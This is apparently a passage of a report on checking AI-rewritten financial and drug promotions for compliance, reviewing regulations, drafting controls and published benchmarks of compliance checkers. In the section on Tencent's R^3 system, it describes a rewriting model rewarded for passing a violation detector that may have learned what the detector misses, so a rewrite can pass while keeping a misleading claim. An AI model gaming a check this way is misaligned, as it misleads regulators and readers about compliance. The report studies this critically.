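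Neither FINRA's notices nor the FDA's filing rules explain how much a model can change an approved text before the text must be approved or filed again. The closest they come is a FINRA exception that applies only to communications another firm has filed and FINRA has cleared. A firm can reuse these without its own principal's approval unless it has "materially altered" them, but the exception doesn't list which alterations are material. The British drug code is stricter, since certified material can't change at all, but it was designed for a process in which people made the changes and had to ask someone else to produce the new version, whereas an employee can now do both in a few seconds.

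To be safe, a firm can treat every edit by a model as a new text. This rule is simple to explain, but it requires a principal to approve even a corrected comma, and employees will be tempted to ignore it. A more practical policy would require new approval only if an edit changes a number, date, hedge, condition, comparison, source or warning. This would catch all four invented pairs. It could still miss a case like the zinc advertisement, where the advertiser kept the same words but broke the rules by printing some of them much larger than the rest.

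Under Notice 26-14, a broker-dealer could write that policy into its procedures, but it would still be guessing what FINRA considers reasonable. It might not find out until an examiner asked about a message already sent to customers.

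## Compliance tools in use and under test

Ordinary software can catch many dropped qualifiers if the firm knows exactly which words must stay. Language models are more useful when a rewrite has changed most of the wording and someone has to decide whether it still makes the same claims. In published tests, though, models often fail to notice omissions, and most benchmarks of compliance checkers test something else, such as whether a chatbot's answer breaks banking rules.

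### Controls around drafting

A claim library is a database of statements that reviewers have approved. A typical entry would hold the exact wording, the evidence for it, the conditions that must accompany it, and its next review date. For pair (a), the library would store the whole sentence with a link to the trial report. The firm would then tell the model to pick claims from the library instead of writing its own.

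Procter & Gamble has deployed a tool called Claim Advisor to create product claims, according to *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025), a paper the company funded. A tool that writes new claims increases the number a firm needs evidence for, whereas a claims library limits it.

"Atomic content" applies the same idea to reusable blocks of text. Eglovitch reports that Virginia Foley uses it to streamline her work and keep copy "brand-compliant", which isn't the same as legally compliant. A firm can stop a benefit from appearing without its condition by putting both in one block, or by setting the software to publish the two blocks only together.

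A firm can lock the wording of compulsory warnings. The model writes only a placeholder, such as CRYPTO-WARNING, and ordinary software replaces it with the official text. The software can also block any draft that lacks the placeholder. But it can't stop the model from introducing the warning with "Here's the notice every investment has to carry", a line that encourages people to skip it.

Firms can also compare each new version with the approved one. Standard comparison software, like that built into word processors, lists every word added or removed. It would catch all four invented pairs at almost no cost, because the edits are almost all deletions. But if a model rewrites a whole page in plain English, nearly every word changes, and the list is too long to help a reviewer.

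FINRA suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs, which are useful after a mistake. If a firm learns that a tool has been cutting "with diet and exercise", it can search the logs for every email that lost the phrase.

Many of these controls ignore formatting. Jason Cober, who spent 17 years at the FDA, including eight as a lead project manager in its drug promotion office, told the same conference that he had asked ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate a warning letter. According to Eglovitch, neither program detected that some of the letter's text was underlined for emphasis. This is one anecdote, and the models may never have received the underlining, because software often strips formatting when it extracts text. A compliance checker that receives only plain text couldn't distinguish a prominent warning from one in tiny grey type. Cober did find AI useful for identifying trends in 84 recent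 untitled letters.

### Screening before human review

Software can also screen drafts before a principal or the MLR team sees them. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026), by researchers at the American bank Capital One, describes and tests a system that checks marketing emails against a list of requirements. One sample requirement, which comes close to the problem of dropped qualifiers, is that a bank waiving an account fee for a promotional period must say so in its marketing and give the date when the fee begins. The sample advertisement offers no monthly fees "for the first six months", and reviewers could easily disagree about whether that counts as giving a date.

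The system first searches 460 requirements for the 50 most similar to the draft, which on average include 89% of the relevant ones. A small language model then decides whether the draft breaks each requirement and explains why. In tests where half the drafts broke the requirement, the best model was right 66.5% of the time and caught 74% of the violations. If the two stages' errors are independent, the whole system would catch about 66% of violations.

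A smaller model in the same study caught 92% of violations, but it flagged nearly everything, so its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. A vendor's claim of a high detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate matters even more when most texts are sound. Suppose a firm checks 10,000 items, of which 10% are faulty. A checker that catches 90% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will miss 100 faulty items and raise 900 false alarms. The table also gives results for when only 1% of the items are faulty, and for Capital One's best model, whose published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 41% of sound drafts.

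| | Hypothetical checker, 10% faulty | Hypothetical checker, 1% faulty | Capital One's best model, 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items caught | 900 | 90 | 740 |
| Faulty items missed | 100 | 10 | 260 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 | About 3,700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 8% | 17% |

The hypothetical checker could still save time. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each item would need 90 hours to read the 1,800 flagged items in the first column, compared with 500 hours for the full queue. Capital One's model would be much harder to use, because each email has about ten relevant requirements, and an email that met all ten would get about four false alarms on average.

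Those figures probably understate what a bank could achieve now, because the models had only 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The data is artificial, since an AI model inserted the violations and confirmed they were there. Purpura and colleagues didn't measure how well human reviewers do on the same drafts, and they recommend using the tool only under human supervision.

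### Rewriting until the text passes

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has tested a system that both checks and repairs advertisements. *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's platform rejects millions of advertisements a day. The system extracts the speech and on-screen text from a rejected video, rewrites the offending sentences, and puts the new words back using a clone of the speaker's voice.

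The researchers trained the rewriting model by rewarding it for text that passed the platform's violation detector. With that reward alone, 90% of its rewrites passed, but it changed more than 11 sentences per advertisement. They then added rewards for making fewer changes and for keeping the advertiser's message. The final model changed about 7.5 sentences, and 85.5% of its rewrites passed. In all, 81% passed and were fluent and faithful to the original message, as judged by another AI model.

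In a three-day trial on the live platform, advertisers accepted 21% more of the final model's rewrites than of an earlier version's. Tencent withheld the actual acceptance rates as commercially sensitive. Acceptance is also weak evidence of compliance, because an advertiser whose video has been taken down has a strong incentive to accept a rewrite that restores it.

"Compliant" here means that Tencent's detector no longer flags the text. Chen and colleagues used the same detector to reward the model in training and to score it in testing, so the model may have learned what the detector misses. They acknowledge that their system depends on one moderation system and one set of rules, and that changes to either may require retraining.

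A rewrite that keeps the advertiser's message can also keep the original problem. One of the paper's examples of misleading exaggeration is a promise that a cream will make people look 20 years younger instantly. If a rewrite removes the number but still promises instant youth, it may pass the detector while leaving the net impression unchanged. The model also has no access to the advertiser's evidence. Another example of a violation is the claim that a course has helped 5,000 students pass an exam, which American or British rules would allow if the company could prove it.

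### How a meaning check works

A meaning check compares the claims in two texts rather than their wording. The software splits the approved and edited texts into separate claims, then uses a language model to check whether each text implies the other's claims. It reports an approved claim as lost if the edited text doesn't imply it, and a claim in the edited text as added if the approved text doesn't imply it.

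A compliance check needs to test implication in both directions. *Propaganda AI* (2025) treats two texts as equivalent only if each implies the other. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025), which compares factual content for a different purpose, tells the model to treat two texts as equivalent if one contains a subset of the other's information, and to ignore the level of detail if the core facts are the same. All four invented pairs could pass under these instructions, because each short version contains a subset of the long version's information. A firm that buys a tool advertised as checking for "the same meaning" should therefore find out which definition the tool uses.

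The table compares the approved text of pair (b), which has five claims, with three edits. The first is the original "The fund returned 48%." The second keeps every word but moves the warnings behind a "Read more" link. The third reads, "The fund returned 48% over the five years to December 2025. Past performance isn't everything, and values can go down as well as up."

| Approved claim | Short version | Warnings behind a link | Softened version |
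|---|---|---|---|
| The fund returned 48% | Present | Present | Present |
| It took five years | Lost | Present | Present |
| The period ended in December 2025 | Lost | Present | Present |
| Past performance is no guide to future returns | Lost | Present | Arguable |
| Investors may get back less than they put in | Lost | Present | Arguable |

The check works well on the short version and reports four lost claims. It reports nothing for the second edit, although many readers would never see the warnings. To catch this, the software would have to examine the finished page, including type size and anything readers must click to see. For the softened version, the result depends on how strict the model is. A fall in value implies a possible loss, but the softened sentence is much less direct than the approved one.

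The check also tests whether a rewrite follows logically from the approved text, while a regulator considers how readers will understand it. The software won't report "The fund returned 48%" as an added claim, because the approved text implies it, even though some people will take 48% for a single year's return. The check will also treat the approved text as correct even if it is incomplete, as this one was because it didn't give the effect of charges.

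Simple meaning checks have done poorly on omissions in tests. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used 80 pairs of summaries in which one version left out a particular fact. The omitted facts included 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. The best conventional check, which tested whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that a check rates a summary with an omission as more suspicious than one without.

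Their own method changes the source instead of questioning the summary. Applied to pair (b), it would change "five years" in the approved text to "three years" and use a language model to calculate the probability of the edited text given the approved text, before and after that change. If the edited text still mentions five years, it should become less probable. The probability of "The fund returned 48%" should hardly change, which suggests that the period is missing.

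This method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four fairly small models. But harmless rewording of the source also changed the probabilities, and once Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for this, the scores were 0.59 to 0.62. The adjusted figures come from single changes to the source, while the higher ones average results from up to three. Someone also has to specify which fact the method should look for.

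### Noticing what is missing

A language model used as a checker may overlook the same words it tends to delete. Models have long been better at spotting additions than omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a score that combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. When the researchers inserted lines into poems and code instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86%.

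The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they could miss a single phrase dropped from a promotion. They did better when a placeholder marked each gap, perhaps because it gave them text to detect. Newer models have since replaced all 14 that were tested, and ordinary comparison software could find the missing lines without AI.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same difference when models reviewed answer keys that researchers had altered by adding wrong answers or deleting correct ones. Two versions of Qwen2.5 caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the deletions. The largest version caught 37.5% of the deletions, but it also suggested more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already correct, which a reviewer would have had to reject.

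The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check AI-written notes against consultation transcripts. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs such checks. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct and one faulty note. The faulty note omitted the main statement of a fact in 298 pairs and contained something added or altered in the rest.

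Researchers tested eight versions of the usual method, in which a model reads the whole note and gives a verdict. When the fault was an addition or alteration, the models rated the faulty note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50–63%, where 50% is chance. When asked to answer yes or no on whether the note was complete, the models flagged 40–42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of the correct notes.

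Changing the model's task helped more than rewording the question. In the better methods, the model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each is in the note. One version caught 37% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of correct notes. Another caught 25% and wrongly flagged 3%. In the hypothetical queue of 10,000 items with 1,000 faulty, the first version would catch 369 faults, miss 631 and raise about 560 false alarms.

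These results may not reflect how well the best available checkers perform, because the eight basic versions had to answer without extended reasoning. Two of them were also run on a Gemini model that did reason. It was still much better at detecting additions than omissions, but one version caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. Buying the checker from a different vendor than the writing tool therefore may not solve the problem.

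Human reviewers also miss many problems. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions. The doctors caught factual errors at about the same rate, so they didn't seem to share the models' particular difficulty with omissions.

A firm checking a promotion has an advantage over a clinic, because its claim library can supply the list of facts. For pair (d), the firm can ask the model, "Does this text tell people with severe kidney disease not to take the drug?" instead of asking whether anything important is missing. This fits the earlier finding that models judge research claims better when asked directly. I'd trust a model that drops qualifiers to answer that question more than to decide which qualifiers matter, though none of these studies tested the method on promotions.

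Both of the better methods still failed to catch an omission when a note repeated the missing fact under another heading. In a drug promotion, a checker might find "severe kidney disease" in the small print and pass the text even though the warning no longer appears beside the benefit.

### Benchmarks of compliance checkers

General-purpose safety filters are a poor substitute for compliance tools. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at Bloomberg tested open-source filters on risks specific to finance and found that the filters missed most of them. Such filters are designed to detect content like toxic language or instructions for crimes, so they can miss a fund promotion whose only fault is that it has no risk warning.

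*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker for Chinese financial rules and a test of 1,020 questions to a chatbot and its answers. An AI model extracted the kinds of violation from 3,120 regulatory documents, and three financial experts labelled the test items. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of them, then discussed the rest and discarded 30 they couldn't settle. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The first row is calculated from the share of test items that broke the rules.

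| Checker | Users' questions | Chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 84.3 | 47.2 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, a general safety filter | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |

A program that flagged everything would score higher than GPT-5.1 on users' questions, because 73% of them broke the rules. The scores on answers are more informative, because only 31% of the answers broke the rules. FinGuard did well on answers, but Dou and colleagues used the same process to produce its training data and the test, which probably gave it an advantage.

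Adapting FinGuard to ten previously unseen policy documents raised its F1 score from 68 to 94. However, all 100 test questions broke the rules, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100. The study reports no score for human reviewers and covers neither English nor promotional text.

Only one of the three large benchmarks includes human scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, tested 24 models on 4,435 questions about AI law, covering bias, fairness, privacy and social values. GPT 5.5 scored 79.3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9, and three legal experts averaged 72.8.

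This result doesn't show that GPT 5.5 is a better compliance lawyer than the experts. They answered a sample of about 2% of the questions, without the internet or reference books, and gave brief explanations. The scoring favours thorough answers, since 60% of the marks are for mentioning required points. The other 40% are for avoiding prohibited content, so a blank answer would apparently score 40, which is higher than the scores of ten of the 24 models.

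The experts also did better than GPT 5.5 on privacy, scoring 91 to 93 compared with 81 to 84. GPT 5.5 did far better on social values, where the experts scored 60. Checking a promotion against written rules seems more like the privacy questions than the social values ones, though Zhang and colleagues did not test any promotions.

*FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reason not to choose a checker by its overall score. This Chinese-language test has 9,742 items on financial risk and compliance and includes 11 practical tasks, such as extracting information and selecting the rule that applies. Across the 33 model set-ups compared, rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The set-up with the highest score for financial knowledge scored 18 points below the best one on extracting information.

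The study also tested whether models request more evidence when needed, using 680 decision points from real case reviews. When Qwen3.7-Max requested evidence, it chose the right item 88% of the time, the best rate of any model, but it made requests in only 58% of the cases where the human reviewer had done so. A compliance checker needs the same ability when a draft refers to a clinical trial that isn't attached. The study compares the models' choices with recorded human decisions but, like FinGuard, doesn't score human reviewers on the same tasks.

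Drug promotion doesn't seem to have a comparable public benchmark. *RegGuard* (2026) presents an assistant that helps drug companies interpret regulations, with compliance officers checking the results. *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024) deals more directly with promotion and points out that a use can be off-label because of the patients, the dose or the form of the drug, even if the drug is approved for the disease. A checker that looked only for the name of the disease would therefore miss many of the edits the FDA objects to.

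The FDA's letters could provide part of a benchmark, because they identify the wording at fault and the approved label is public. But the letters cover only promotions the agency objected to. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need compliant promotions, and the absence of a letter doesn't prove that a promotion is compliant.

### Whether reviewers come to rely on the tool

In the hypothetical queue, the checker passes 8,200 items, of which 100 are faulty. A reviewer who reads them all will find about one faulty item in every 82, and most people would probably start skimming long before the end. Half of the flagged items are false alarms, so a reviewer may get used to dismissing flags and dismiss some correct ones too.

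Purpura and colleagues designed their system to give reasons so that users could reject bad ones, but a wrong reason can still look authoritative. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) lists the mistakes models made when checking influencers' posts against advertising rules. The models cited an article that doesn't exist, cited real articles for things they don't cover, and listed several articles without making clear which code each came from. A reviewer who knows the code well would notice these mistakes, but a busy one might accept the explanation because it contains an article number.

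FinGuard, EADC and FinRiskAtlas all test the model alone, so they can't show whether a person using it catches more faults than a person working without it. This matters more if firms are allowed to replace some principal approvals with software, which several firms told FINRA they would like to do.

A firm can test its reviewers by planting texts with known faults among those the tool has passed, much as airports test baggage screeners. It could also hide the tool's result on a random selection of these texts. If reviewers find fewer of the planted faults when they can see that the tool passed a text, they are relying on it too much. The firm could then make reviewers record their own decision before they see the result, although this would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.
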